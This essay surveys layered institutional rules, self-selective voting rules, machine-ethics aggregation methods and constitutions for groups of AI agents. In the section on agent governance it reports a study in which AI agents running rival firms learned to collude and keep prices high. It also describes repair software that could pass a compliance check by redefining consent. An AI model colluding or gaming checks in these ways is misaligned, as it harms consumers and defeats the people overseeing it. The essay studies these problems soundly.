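The 2017 version can also compare rules written in different vocabularies. Human rights charters use words such as "fair" and "private", while national laws specify who must store which records. King and colleagues write obl(a, d) for an obligation that a happen no later than deadline d, and pro(a, d) for a prohibition on a happening before d. Since a can itself be an obligation or prohibition, pro(obl(a, d), never) means that nobody may ever impose an obligation to do a by d. (The deadline "never" doesn't arrive, so the prohibition is permanent.)

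A program then checks the lower institution's design as follows:

1. It gives every institution the same sequence of events, real or hypothetical.
2. It applies each institution's constitutive rules to determine what the events count as, and its norms to determine which obligations and prohibitions result.
3. It passes the lower institution's obligations and prohibitions up to the institution above.
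4. It translates them into the higher institution's more abstract terms, using the higher institution's constitutive rules.
5. It records a violation if a translated norm is something the higher institution forbids.

The translation in step 4 treats obligations and prohibitions differently. Suppose surgery and medication are the only things that count as treatment. A rule that obliges staff to perform surgery also obliges them to provide treatment, because surgery is a treatment. But a rule that forbids surgery doesn't forbid treatment, because staff can still give medication. In general, if a₁, …, aₙ are all the ways of doing b, an obligation to do any one of them counts as an obligation to do b, but only prohibitions on all of them count as a prohibition on b.

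### The EU's data retention directive

King and colleagues test the framework on a real conflict between three levels of law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is at the top. The Data Retention Directive of 2006 is below it, and required member states to make communications companies store metadata, such as the time and place of a phone call, for 6 to 24 months. The UK's 2009 regulations implementing the directive are at the bottom. In 2014 the European Court of Justice annulled the directive because it violated the charter.

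The model has an internet provider and a user called Ada. The directive obliges the UK to oblige the provider to store Ada's metadata:

obl(obl(store Ada's metadata, now), now)

The program translates this norm into the charter's terms in three steps. Storing metadata counts as storing personal data. Storing personal data counts as processing it without consent if Ada hasn't consented. Obliging someone to process data without consent counts as unfair data processing. The charter permanently prohibits unfair data processing, so the program records a violation. If Ada consents, the second step no longer holds and the directive complies with the charter in her case.

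In King and colleagues' formalisation, the charter contains no explicit norm about norms. It prohibits unfair data processing but doesn't mention laws that require such processing. The charter governs the directive only because they interpret an obligation to process data unfairly as a form of unfair processing. The case also shows that checking a rule only against the level immediately above isn't enough. The UK's storage period was within the directive's limits, but the directive itself violated the charter.

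The model simplifies the court's reasoning by making everything depend on consent, whereas the court relied heavily on whether the interference with privacy was proportionate to its purpose. A legislator who trusted the model might conclude that adding a consent checkbox would solve the problem, even if the scheme still collected far more data than it needed.

### A charter against treatment without consent

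Now suppose a patient-rights charter forbids any hospital rule that obliges staff to treat without consent. In the notation above, for every deadline d,

pro(obl(treat without consent, d), never)

The hospital has a rule that once the ethics committee approves a treatment, ward staff must give it within 24 hours. Under the charter's constitutive rules, treating a patient counts as treating without consent if she has never consented or has withdrawn her consent.

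| Monday | Event | Obligation on staff | Check against the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The patient consents | none | no violation |
| 12:00 | The committee approves | treat by noon on Tuesday | no violation |
| 18:00 | The patient withdraws consent | treat by noon on Tuesday | violation |

In King and colleagues' framework, an obligation continues until it's met or something else ends it. No hospital rule ends this one when the patient changes her mind, so at 18:00 it becomes an obligation to treat her without her consent. The committee may have been unanimous and right about everything at noon, so a better way of counting votes wouldn't have helped. The hospital needs to add a rule that ends the obligation to treat when a patient withdraws consent. It could have discovered this before adopting the policy by running the program on an imaginary patient who changes her mind.

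The charter still leaves gaps. It forbids only obligations, so a hospital with no rule about consent complies, as does one that pays doctors a bonus for every treatment. To close the first gap, the charter could require each hospital to forbid treatment without consent:

obl(pro(treat without consent, never), now)

A hospital that forbids only surgery without consent wouldn't meet this requirement, because medication without consent would still be allowed. Neither norm prevents the bonus, which gives doctors a motive to ignore refusals but doesn't oblige them to do anything.

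The definition of consent also belongs in the charter. If the hospital could decide that being admitted counts as consenting to everything, that one rule would make all its policies comply. King's framework includes software that suggests how to repair a non-compliant institution with as few rule changes as possible. If the software could edit the definition of consent, it might well suggest this repair, since it takes only one change.

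### Who chooses the rule for choosing rules?

Somebody also had to adopt the charter, presumably by some procedure, and somebody had to choose that procedure. The committee faces the same regress if it votes on its own voting rule, because it needs a rule for that vote too.

It would help if a society that used a good voting rule to choose among rival rules chose that same rule. Koray calls a rule with this property *self-selective*, and assumes that voters rank the rules by the results they would give in the original decision.

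The 23 voters who ranked A, B and C show how this can fail. The Borda count chose C, instant runoff chose A, and ranked pairs chose B. Their majority preferences form a cycle, with A over B, B over C, and C over A. If all three rules are on the ballot, a vote among them has the same pattern as the vote among A, B and C, so each rule chooses itself. But each rejects itself against a certain single rival:

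| Rule in use | Rival | Results they would give | Rule chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Ranked pairs | C or B | Ranked pairs |
| Ranked pairs | Instant runoff | B or A | Instant runoff |
| Instant runoff | Borda count | A or C | Borda count |

With only two candidates, all three methods follow the majority. Because of the cycle, some other option always beats the one the rule picks, so a rival rule that picks that other option will win.

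Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, proved that the problem is general. Among rules that treat all options alike and choose any option that everyone ranks first, only a dictatorship selects itself whatever the voters' rankings and the rival rules. It does so because the dictator's favourite rule is one that gives her what she wants, and her own rule does that. The other rules fail for reasons closely related to Arrow's theorem.

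To pass Koray's test, a voting rule has to survive against all possible rivals, including some that nobody would propose, so the theorem doesn't show that every choice of voting rule is arbitrary. A later paper, *Self-selective social choice functions*, adds a constitution that excludes inefficient rules. Shortening the list of rivals makes the test easier to pass, but it wouldn't help the 23 voters, because they don't unanimously rank any of their three options below another.

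Koray's voters also know how each rule would settle the decision in front of them, which people who write a constitution usually don't. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* describes this as choosing rules under ignorance of the future. A committee member who doesn't know whether ranked pairs will favour her next year has to judge it on something else, such as whether it treats members equally.

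Entrenchment then prevents people from reopening the choice whenever they dislike a result. Without it, a hospital board of nine could validly vote to reduce its quorum from seven to three. Three members could then meet alone and abolish the ethics committee, which they couldn't have done a day earlier. King notes that it is difficult to determine whether a rule change is legal when each change can alter the conditions for the next.

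Even an entrenched constitution can't authorise its own adoption. The chain of rules authorising other rules probably has to end with a rule that people accept in practice. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites the social contract tradition, in which people become a society by accepting shared constraints as the terms of living together. Acceptance explains why the rule is in force, but it doesn't show whether the rule is good.

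### Rules for groups of AI agents

Computer scientists have designed institutions for software agents for decades. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts the older systems with groups of language models that follow rules in ordinary language. The older systems had formal rules, which let designers prove that certain bad outcomes couldn't occur if agents complied. Groups of language models can develop their own conventions, and a small minority can change the whole group's convention if it reaches a critical size and consistently promotes an alternative.

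In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), a constitution is a set of written rules with priority levels, so agents know which to follow when two conflict. The paper describes a way to search for good constitutions automatically. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compares this method with letting the agents make their own rules.

Their groups had six agents, all running the same language model, and an overseer removed the worst performer every ten turns. Some groups had no constitution. Others started with a blank one, and every ten turns each agent could propose up to two amendments, which passed by majority vote. The remaining groups received a fixed constitution that another program had developed beforehand over 30 rounds of search. The researchers scored each group from its productivity P, survival rate V and harm C, all between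 0 and 1:

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

The highest possible score was about 0.60, because the overseer's removals limited survival.

In one game, each agent received ten tokens per round and could put any number of them into a shared pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally among the players. With six players, each contributed token returned a quarter of a token to its contributor and 1.5 tokens to the group as a whole. Under the fixed constitution, agents were to contribute all ten tokens and spend a token punishing anyone who gave less. Groups with this constitution scored 0.472 on average, against 0.376 for groups that voted on their rules. The fixed constitution also did better in a game of gathering resources and building, where it eliminated conflict. In a trading game, neither constitution made a significant difference.

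Niranjani and colleagues then reduced the multiplier to 0.75, so that every contribution destroyed value. Groups under the fixed constitution still had to contribute and scored 0.477, lower than groups with no constitution. Groups that voted on their rules could see the new multiplier and scored 0.536.

According to Niranjani and colleagues, no self-governing group in 30 runs proposed punishment, perhaps because members are reluctant to authorise sanctions against themselves. But the rules they report from these groups include a 5% penalty for low contributions. The claim is more plausible if it means that no group asked members to pay to punish each other. All the agents used the same model, so their reluctance may come from that model rather than from self-government.

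*Institutional AI* tested whether written rules work without enforcement. Pairs of AI agents ran competing firms and repeatedly decided how much of several products to make. Such agents can learn, without being told to collude, to divide the market between them, which keeps prices high. The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions: no rules against collusion, a written prohibition in the agents' instructions, and a public system of rules with sanctions.

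In the last condition, a public document listed a firm's possible legal states, what would move it between them, the penalties, and how it could return to good standing. One program checked the market results for evidence of collusion. Another applied only the penalties in the document and kept a permanent log. Neither program changed the agents' decisions directly.

Severe collusion occurred in half of the runs without rules and in 5.6% of those with the enforced system. The written prohibition alone produced no reliable improvement. These results are fairly strong evidence that consequences mattered more than the wording of a rule, at least in this simulated market. But a system that infers collusion from market results could also punish firms that reached the same results independently. *Governance by Design* (2026) proposes courts for agent societies, with appeals and records of precedent,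 partly to help agents that were wrongly punished.

These experiments mostly concern Ostrom's operational level. Niranjani and colleagues' self-governing groups also made collective choices, but the researchers fixed the voting rule, and the agents couldn't entrench anything. The researchers suggest combining the approaches by having agents start with a constitution found by search and amend it as conditions change. The researchers would then have to decide which parts a majority of agents may amend, and whether a majority may repeal the rule on punishment.

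### Compliance and justice

A rule can comply with every rule above it and still be unjust. A charter might require hospitals to treat citizens before foreigners, whatever their medical needs. A hospital that followed this rule would pass King and colleagues' check, and one that treated the sickest first would fail. King and colleagues don't claim that compliance makes a rule just. They describe institutions as guiding societies towards "subjectively-ideal" behaviour, which leaves open whose ideal it is and whether it's a good one.

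Adding a higher level can correct an unjust charter only if the higher level is better. Someone has to defend the rules at the top, and the links between levels, by argument. The program can derive the violation once it has the premise that obliging people to process data without consent counts as unfair. But that premise is a moral judgment, and the judges had to supply something like it first.

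King and colleagues also acknowledge a logical difficulty. If a hospital obliges staff to treat a patient, and she has just withdrawn her consent, it doesn't follow that the hospital meant to oblige them to treat her without consent. The framework assumes that obligations carry over in this way whenever the institution has the relevant constitutive rule. This assumption seems right for protecting the patient, since she is in danger whatever the hospital intended. But it would be a poor basis for blaming whoever wrote the rule, especially if they had no reason to expect the problem.

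Defenders of layered rules can accept all this and still argue that their model is useful. Without it, the hospital might blame the committee or the nurse for a treatment that a badly designed policy required. The model also lets people who think the charter is unjust identify which rule to challenge and who has the power to change it.

### Can a machine hold an institutional role?

In King and colleagues' framework, nothing prevents an institution from giving a role to a machine. If the hospital adopts a rule that an AI system's output counts as approval, the output counts as approval in that hospital. Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, argues that existing robots can perform tasks in an institution but can't really hold roles in it.

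He distinguishes organisations from institutions. An organisation coordinates people's actions towards shared ends, whether good, bad or neutral. An institution, on his account, exists to provide a collective good, such as health care, security or knowledge. Most organisations are also institutions. Two robots can lift a piano onto a truck together by adjusting to each other's movements, and robots that regularly move furniture around a warehouse might occupy a simple organisational role. But the roles of doctor, teacher and police officer partly consist of rights and duties, many of them moral.

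Miller thinks robots fail to meet two requirements for such roles. They can't choose their ultimate ends, which people program into them, so they can't help decide what an institution should aim at. This matters because institutional aims are often vague and need interpretation as circumstances change. Robots also can't recognise moral considerations and act for their sake. A robot could obey a rule against killing, but not because killing is wrong. Miller connects this with caring, which he thinks requires moral beliefs, intentions and emotions.

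Miller limits his argument to existing robots, and some parts of it have aged better than others. Now that language models can discuss moral reasons, it's harder to argue that machines can't recognise them in any sense, though this doesn't show that machines can act for those reasons. The requirement about ends may also exclude too many people. A hospital porter has real duties to patients but little say in what the hospital is for. Miller could reply that the porter can at least question the hospital's aims and refuse an order that conflicts with them.

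*Robot rights in joint action* (2022) argues that even a robot without feelings can have entitlements against the people it works with, because we sensibly criticise a partner who acts wrongly in a joint task. But if a nurse lets go of a stretcher that she and a robot are carrying, we can explain the criticism by the wrong she does to the patient, without giving the robot any rights. Even if the robot does have an entitlement, that is not enough for it to hold a role such as doctor, which also requires duties.

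Suppose an AI system confirms that a consent form has a signature and the right date and treatment, but the patient is crying and says her son made her sign. The system's approval may still be valid under the hospital's rules. A human consent officer could decide that the form doesn't serve its purpose and stop the treatment, even if no rule covers the case. The AI system might do the same if it had access to the conversation and the power to stop the treatment. Miller would still want a human to hold the role, because only someone who can have the duty can fail to fulfil it. The hospital could let the system check the form and give a named person the authority to approve it, provided that person has time to talk to the patient.

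## The case for moral reasons over votes

A hospital can give someone the authority to approve a treatment, but that person still has to work out whether giving it is right. If she asks the ethics committee and hears only that two of its three members are against it, she learns what they think but not why. To find out what is wrong with the treatment, she needs to hear one member's point about the patient's state of mind and the other's about the prognosis, and then judge how good those points are.

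Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, defend moral reasoning for machines. They accept that voting has a place but argue that it can't replace moral reasoning, because whoever sets up a vote has to make moral choices first.

### From evaluation to decision

Baum and Slavkovik divide moral decision-making into three stages. In *moral evaluation*, the agent identifies which features of each option matter morally in the context and compares the options on those features. In *moral assessment*, it sorts the options into permissible and impermissible. In *moral decision*, it chooses a permissible option, where efficiency or a user's tastes may influence the choice, and carries it out. If no option is permissible, the agent needs a fallback, such as asking a human or taking the least objectionable option.

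Their example is a content-moderation program that has to decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", the Vietnam War photograph of a naked child. The post is a news article about the dangers of chemical weapons. The program ignores the hour of posting and the author's name, and evaluates the two options by three other features:

| | Shows a naked child | Is in the public domain | Is historically important |
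|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | + | neutral | − |
| Keep the post | − | + | + |

If the program counts the pluses, keeping the post wins by two to one. It could instead judge each option only by its most decisive feature. If the photograph's historical importance matters most in judging removal, and the child's nakedness matters most in judging whether to keep the post, both options get a minus and they tie.

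Designers must also choose how to combine the features when they assess the options. If an option needs two pluses to be permissible, only keeping the post is permissible. If a single minus is enough to rule an option out, neither option is permissible. This choice can therefore change the verdict even when everyone agrees on the table.

### Combining values, uncertainties and people

*Value aggregation* combines the morally relevant features of an option into an overall evaluation. The features may be benefits and harms to different people, or values of different kinds, such as dignity and historical truth. Baum and Slavkovik propose four minimal conditions:

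- A single value stays as it is.
- Adding a morally neutral value changes nothing.
- Adding a good value always improves the total.
- Improving one value never makes the total worse.

Even these conditions exclude some familiar rules. If an option has one good feature worth 0.8 and we add a neutral one worth 0, the average falls to 0.4, so averaging violates the second condition. Judging an option only by its most decisive feature violates the third, because adding a small benefit doesn't change the judgment. Some philosophers would defend that rule, so adopting these conditions already means taking a side in an ethical dispute.

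*Uncertainty aggregation* is for an agent who doesn't know the facts or doesn't know which moral view is right. The moderation program might not know whether the readers are adults or schoolchildren, or whether historical memory matters more than dignity. Baum and Slavkovik define the overall value of an option a as

u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) · v(a, c)

where c is a possible context, v is a possible moral view, Pr(c, v) is the probability that both are correct, and v(a, c) is the value of a on that view in that context.

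*Social aggregation* combines the judgments or preferences of different people, and includes all the voting rules the committee might use. In Baum and Slavkovik's model, it fits most naturally at the last stage, when several options are permissible and people disagree about which they prefer. By then, someone has decided which features matter and how good an option must be. If people vote on the whole question instead, each voter makes those decisions privately, and the result doesn't show how.

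They also think some questions shouldn't go to a vote at all. Someone who objects to nudity may want her own phone to block such pictures, and a survey of other people's views would be a poor reason to override her. This applies Sen's idea that each person should have the final say over some private matters.

### What a vote takes for granted

Baum and Slavkovik build on *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* by Seth Baum (2020), a different author. He argues that society has no single collective moral view for an AI system to discover. What the system finds depends on three decisions: whose views count (*standing*), how to identify those views (*measurement*), and how to combine them (*aggregation*).

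The ethics committee's case raises problems of standing, measurement and aggregation. The patient has no standing as a voter. The hospital could measure members' views by asking them whether the treatment is permissible or by watching what they do with their own patients, and the results might differ. The method of aggregation also matters, because the same opinions lead to approval under the premise-based procedure and refusal under a vote on the conclusion.

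The way people's values are measured can greatly change the result. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ran from −6%, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes the future worth nothing. Some of this variation comes from what the studies asked about, such as money or health, but Baum thinks much of it comes from the method. A self-driving car that learned from its owner would face a similar problem if she drove fast but said people should drive slowly to protect the environment.

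Designers can't avoid these decisions by telling an AI system to work out who should vote, since its answer will depend on whom it consults first. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

Baum also finds a tension between two common arguments for voting. One is that nobody should impose their moral views on everyone else. The other is that crowds make better decisions than individuals. But the second argument needs a standard for what counts as better, and if the standard doesn't come from the crowd, someone has to impose it.

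These arguments are strongest against people who use voting to avoid doing ethics, and weaker against Conitzer and colleagues, who discuss at length who should vote and by which rule. A defender of voting can agree that setting up a vote involves moral choices and still think a vote is the fairest way to settle the remaining questions.

### A committee of theories in one mind

A physician deciding by herself may know all the facts and still be unsure which moral theory is right. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty*. We can picture the theories as disagreeing members of a committee inside her mind. Each theory is weighted by her *credence* in it, meaning how likely she thinks it is to be right.

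Suppose a patient has signed a consent form without really making up her mind. The physician has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which only the patient's welfare matters, and 0.4 in a theory on which treating her in this state is a serious wrong. The score of an option on a theory is its *choiceworthiness*:

| | Welfare theory (0.6) | Consent theory (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| X: treat her | 10 | −20 |
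| Y: don't treat her | 0 | 0 |

If the physician follows the likelier theory, she chooses X. If she *maximises expected choiceworthiness*, she multiplies each score by her credence in the theory and adds the results:

X: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Y: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0

She then chooses Y, because a 40% chance of doing something seriously wrong outweighs a 60% chance of doing a moderate amount of good. X would be better only if her credence in the welfare theory were above two thirds.

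Following the likelier theory also has a technical defect, because splitting a theory into versions can change the choice. Suppose the welfare theory has two versions that agree about this patient, and the physician gives each a credence of 0.3. The consent theory is now the likeliest single theory, so she switches from X to Y, although she is no more confident in the consent theory than before.

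### Comparing scores across theories

The calculation assumes, without support from either theory, that a point on one theory's scale is worth as much as a point on the other's. If we divide all the consent theory's scores by four, it still ranks Y first, but the expected choiceworthiness of X becomes 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4, and the physician should treat the patient.

One proposal is to rescale every theory's scores so that the gap between the best and worst options is 1. X then has an expected score of 0.6 and Y has 0.4. But with two options, this method always favours whichever option has more than half the credence behind it. It discards information about how much is at stake, which was the reason for not simply following the likelier theory.

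Very large scores cause a different problem. Suppose the physician has a credence of 0.01 in a theory that gives the treatment −10,000, and 0.99 in the welfare theory. The expected choiceworthiness of treating is 9.9 − 100 = −90.1, so a theory she is almost certain is false determines what she does. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. It may be wrong to represent an absolute prohibition with any number.

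William MacAskill has proposed a vote among theories that only rank options, with each theory's votes in proportion to the agent's credence in it. This avoids comparing scores. In the physician's case it selects X by 0.6 to 0.4, so it ignores the stakes too. With three or more options, the theories can produce the same kind of cycle as the committee did over triage.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a *moral parliament*, in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, so a minority always has something to trade.

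Suppose the hospital must also decide whether to fund a screening programme that would use patients' records without asking them. Funding it scores 30 on the welfare theory and −5 on the consent theory, and not funding it scores 0 on both. Without a deal, the welfare delegates expect to get their way on each decision 60% of the time. This gives an expected total of 0.6 × (10 + 30) = 24 on the welfare theory and 0.6 × (−20 − 5) = −15 on the consent theory. If the delegates agree to fund the programme but not to treat the patient, the totals are 30 and −5, so both sides gain without anyone having to compare the two scales.

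Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have studied a formal version, which raises each theory's gain to the power of the credence in that theory, multiplies the results, and selects the agreement with the largest product. If we multiply all of one theory's scores by four, every product grows by the same factor, so the selected agreement stays the same. But the result depends on what would happen without an agreement, which someone has to specify. The patient could also complain that the decision about her treatment was part of a deal over a screening programme that has nothing to do with her.

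### When the option that every theory prefers loses

So far the physician's credences have been the same for every option. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should depend on the circumstances. People often state their moral views in response to simple scenarios with known outcomes, but a real machine may have little time and poor information. Szabo and Modgil think a machine in that position should give less weight to moral theories that require difficult predictions.

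They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. One room contains scarce insulin that many diabetics may need. The other contains an unconscious patient. The robot can deal with only one of the fires, and two theories guide it:

- *Act utilitarianism* judges each action by its consequences.
- *Two-level utilitarianism* follows general rules where they exist and calculates consequences where they don't.

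The robot has a rule to save lives, which covers the patient. No rule covers the insulin, so under both theories the robot has to predict how long the blockade will last. Because the robot's computer is too slow to make reliable predictions, Szabo and Modgil multiply a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever its score depends on calculation. They then rescale the credences for each room to add up to 1.

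| | Insulin: credence | Insulin: score | Patient: credence | Patient: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| **Expected choiceworthiness** | | **2.2** | | **2.61** |

Both theories prefer saving the insulin, but the robot saves the patient. This choice violates the weak Pareto principle, one of Arrow's conditions. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods that adjust credences separately for each action can violate the principle in this way.

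They compare this to *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern found in parts of a dataset disappears or reverses when the parts are combined, and they don't regard it as a fault. In 1973, women who applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, were admitted at a lower rate than men overall, but at a higher rate in four of the six largest departments. The main reason was that women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

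The example is less persuasive as a guide to what the robot should do. With any single pair of credences, the insulin wins by 1 point. The reversal also depends on where the theories' scales start. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores, the gap between them stays the same, but the insulin now wins 1 to 0. With fixed credences, a shift like this would never change the decision. It also seems more natural for a robot with a slow computer to lose confidence in its predictions about the blockade than in utilitarianism.

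### Arguments that attack one another

Scores and credences leave out why a theory favours an option. In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) argues that a machine should deliberate when it has enough time, because deliberation can change its understanding of the case, and the weights it learned in advance may then no longer apply. His example is a robot caring for a man with severe cognitive impairment who is resisting essential treatment. The robot considers harm, autonomy and empathy together and decides to combine minimal sedation with gentle guidance and reassurance. The framework is conceptual and untested, but the example shows that thinking about reasons can produce options that weren't on the original list.

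Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, propose a more formal method. They imagine a "moral council" inside a machine, in which a program represents each stakeholder and argues from that stakeholder's norms. The stakeholders don't take part directly because, as *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains, the machine may have to decide in real time.

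In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where it is illegal. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. The council has five arguments:

- **A (parents):** Tell the parents and not the police, because the family should deal with bad behaviour.
- **B (law):** Tell the police, because the behaviour is illegal.
- **C (manufacturer):** Don't tell the police, because the company should protect its customers' privacy.
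- **D (child):** If the marijuana is for medical use, the behaviour doesn't count as illegal.
- **E (observation):** The marijuana is for recreation.

Arguments can attack one another in three ways. They can have conflicting conclusions, as A and B do. One argument can attack a step in another's reasoning, as D attacks the step from "the child is smoking marijuana" to "this is illegal". An argument can also attack an assumption, as E attacks D's assumption that the use is medical.

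The program looks for sets of arguments that can be accepted together. No argument in a set may attack another, and if an outside argument attacks a member, some member must attack it back. E defeats D, which leaves two sets that no other argument can join. The set containing B and E supports telling the police, while the set containing A, C and E supports not telling them.

The council chooses between the sets by ranking the values behind the arguments, with legality first, then responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good service to customers, and health. Liao and colleagues consider two ways of comparing sets of values. Under the first, the set with the highest-ranked value wins, so the house calls the police. Under the second, the sets tie. If responsibility ranked above legality, the first method would favour the parents. The council therefore uses the arguments to decide whether the medical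 exception applies and the ranking to decide whether the house calls the police.

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that ranks stakeholders only as a last resort. The method first considers how the stakeholders' arguments relate to one another. If this doesn't resolve the dilemma, it combines their norms to see whether their joint expertise does. If that also fails, it applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the context.

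### The hospital committee's arguments

Suppose the ethics committee uses the council's method. Member A argues that the patient should have the treatment because it offers a reasonable prospect of benefit and her signature counts as consent. B replies that she signed without making up her mind, so her signature isn't consent. C replies that patients this ill rarely benefit from it.

If A has no answer, her argument fails and the committee refuses the treatment. The premise-based procedure approved it given the same opinions, because benefit and consent each had two votes. In the council, one unanswered objection to either premise blocks the treatment, however few members hold it.

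If A produces records showing that 30 of the last 50 patients in this condition improved, and C can't fault the records, C's objection fails. Against B, A argues that consent is an act of communication, so it doesn't matter what the patient had privately decided. B answers that consent is an inner choice. A and B attack each other's arguments, and they can't settle this disagreement with hospital records.

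Two sets of arguments now remain. The first contains A's case for treatment, the records and the communicative account of consent, and the second contains the records and B's objection. If B's objection rests on autonomy and A's case on well-being, the committee has to rank these values. If well-being comes first, the committee approves the treatment, even if C still dislikes it and A is the only member who would vote for it.

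The method has at least narrowed the disagreement. The committee no longer needs to argue about the prognosis, and the remaining dispute matters only because the patient hasn't made up her mind. Someone could therefore talk to her again. If she states a clear decision for or against the treatment, both accounts of consent lead to the same decision. The committee might never have thought of talking to her again if it had just voted on whether to treat her today.

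### Comparing the objections of those affected

The committee's arguments so far are about the patient, but she hasn't made any of them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism* gives the people affected a larger role. On his view, an action is permissible if we can justify it by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf and with reasons that anyone in their position could give, so they can't strengthen an objection by adding up the interests of many people.

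*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) turns this view into a procedure. Its example is a home assistant that knows someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell his partner.

Each person first rates how strongly the disclosure affects each value, and the framework drops any rating below 2. The smoker gives his privacy a 3. The partner gives her autonomy a 2, because knowing would let her make better-informed choices. Other rules check that each objection is legitimate. The smoker can object on privacy grounds because the information is his and would go to someone else, but he couldn't if he had consented to the disclosure. Since 3 is greater than 2, his argument defeats hers and the assistant keeps the secret.

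If ten relatives each had an objection of strength 2, the smoker's would still win. This rule protects people from being seriously harmed to give many others small benefits, and is a natural way to defend a patient's right to refuse treatment. But it violates Baum and Slavkovik's condition that adding a good value always improves the total. It also seems too strict for a hospital budget, where one person's objection of strength 3 could block a programme that did nearly as much for each of a thousand others.

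In the hospital case, applying the framework would mean considering the patient's own objections instead of having the committee's members vote. C couldn't object to the treatment merely because it might harm her. The members might still help establish the facts, which Marcos-Vidal and colleagues recommend keeping separate from the moral reasons.

### Who sets the weights?

Defenders of voting can reply that somebody has to set the weights in all these methods. Liao and colleagues assumed in 2019 that certification authorities would supply a ranking of values, and admitted that producing it might need another layer of argument. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues say that designers would typically set the strengths of people's reasons or infer them from context. Szabo and Modgil treat the credence in a theory as the share of people who support it, which is effectively a vote. Seth Baum himself concedes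 that approaches without voting face similar questions, such as whether to count future generations.

This reply shows that moral reasoning can't entirely avoid the problems of voting. A ranking of values needs a source, and if the committee's members disagree about the ranking, they need some way to combine their views. Reasoning doesn't prevent dishonesty either. If the smoker's partner had claimed a strength of 4 for her autonomy, the assistant would have told her.

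But the reply doesn't show that voting is at least as good as weighing reasons. Some conclusions don't depend on the weights. C's objection, for example, failed because the records contradicted it, so it would have failed under any ranking of values. Where weights matter, they may not need to be exact. In the physician's case, three people with credences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.65 in the welfare theory would all choose not to treat the patient, provided they agreed on the scores. They would need to settle their disagreement only if someone's credence were above two thirds.

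Explicit weights are also easier to challenge. If the committee tells the patient that it ranked her autonomy above her well-being, she can reply that it has misunderstood what she wants, which she can't do if she is told only that the vote was two to one. Baum and Slavkovik want people to be able to see and revise a system's assumptions. That is difficult with a reward model that learns from thousands of comparisons, and it wouldn't be much easier with a language model that produces plausible reasons after the decision.

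The case for voting is stronger when argument can't settle a disagreement. If A and B understand each other perfectly and still disagree about what consent is, it isn't obvious why a software designer's view should prevail over theirs. The hospital could let staff and patients vote on how to rank autonomy and well-being, before anyone knows which patient the ranking will affect. That would give future patients some say in the committee's decisions. It would also give people a reason to try to influence the vote. Baum (2024) sees this danger in any AI system that takes its values from society as a whole, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*.

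## Who is responsible when a group decides

Suppose the committee approves the treatment, the ward gives it, and the patient's daughter then shows that her mother was too confused to consent. The hospital has to say who wronged the patient. Member A had only one of the three votes. Member B said all along that there was no consent. The ward staff did what the committee had approved, and the people who wrote the voting procedure had never heard of this patient.

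Pettit argued in 2007 that a group can be responsible for an outcome even though none of its members is, and called this the "problem of no hands". Braham and van Hees (2009) reply in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that such conclusions are drawn too quickly. On a third view, we can find a responsible individual if we also ask who could have ensured that somebody was answerable. The dispute is about moral responsibility for what has already happened. In *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, Collins distinguishes this from merely causing something and from having duties about the future.

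### Having had a way to prevent it

Much of the formal work starts from the principle that nobody is morally responsible for an action they couldn't have avoided. Harry Frankfurt argued against this principle in 1969, but it is easy to make precise. An agent is *counterfactually responsible* for an outcome if the outcome happened and the agent had, at some point, a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did.

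Jiang and Naumov illustrate this with factories beside a river, an example they adapt from Joseph Halpern. It takes 15 kg of a pollutant to kill the fish. Suppose factory A has 20 kg, factory B has 10 kg, and both dump everything. Only A is responsible, because A could have saved the fish whatever B did, while B could not have saved them once A dumped its 20 kg. If each has 10 kg and dumps it all, both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish by holding back. When two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome, there is *diffusion of responsibility*.

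If each factory instead has 20 kg, either can kill the fish by itself. When the factories act at the same moment, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, because the other may dump. The fish die under (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), where A's choice comes first, 1 means dumping and 0 means holding back. Nobody is counterfactually responsible in any of these cases. Together they form the *responsibility gap*, the set of outcomes that violate a moral constraint (here, that the fish should live) although no single agent is responsible.

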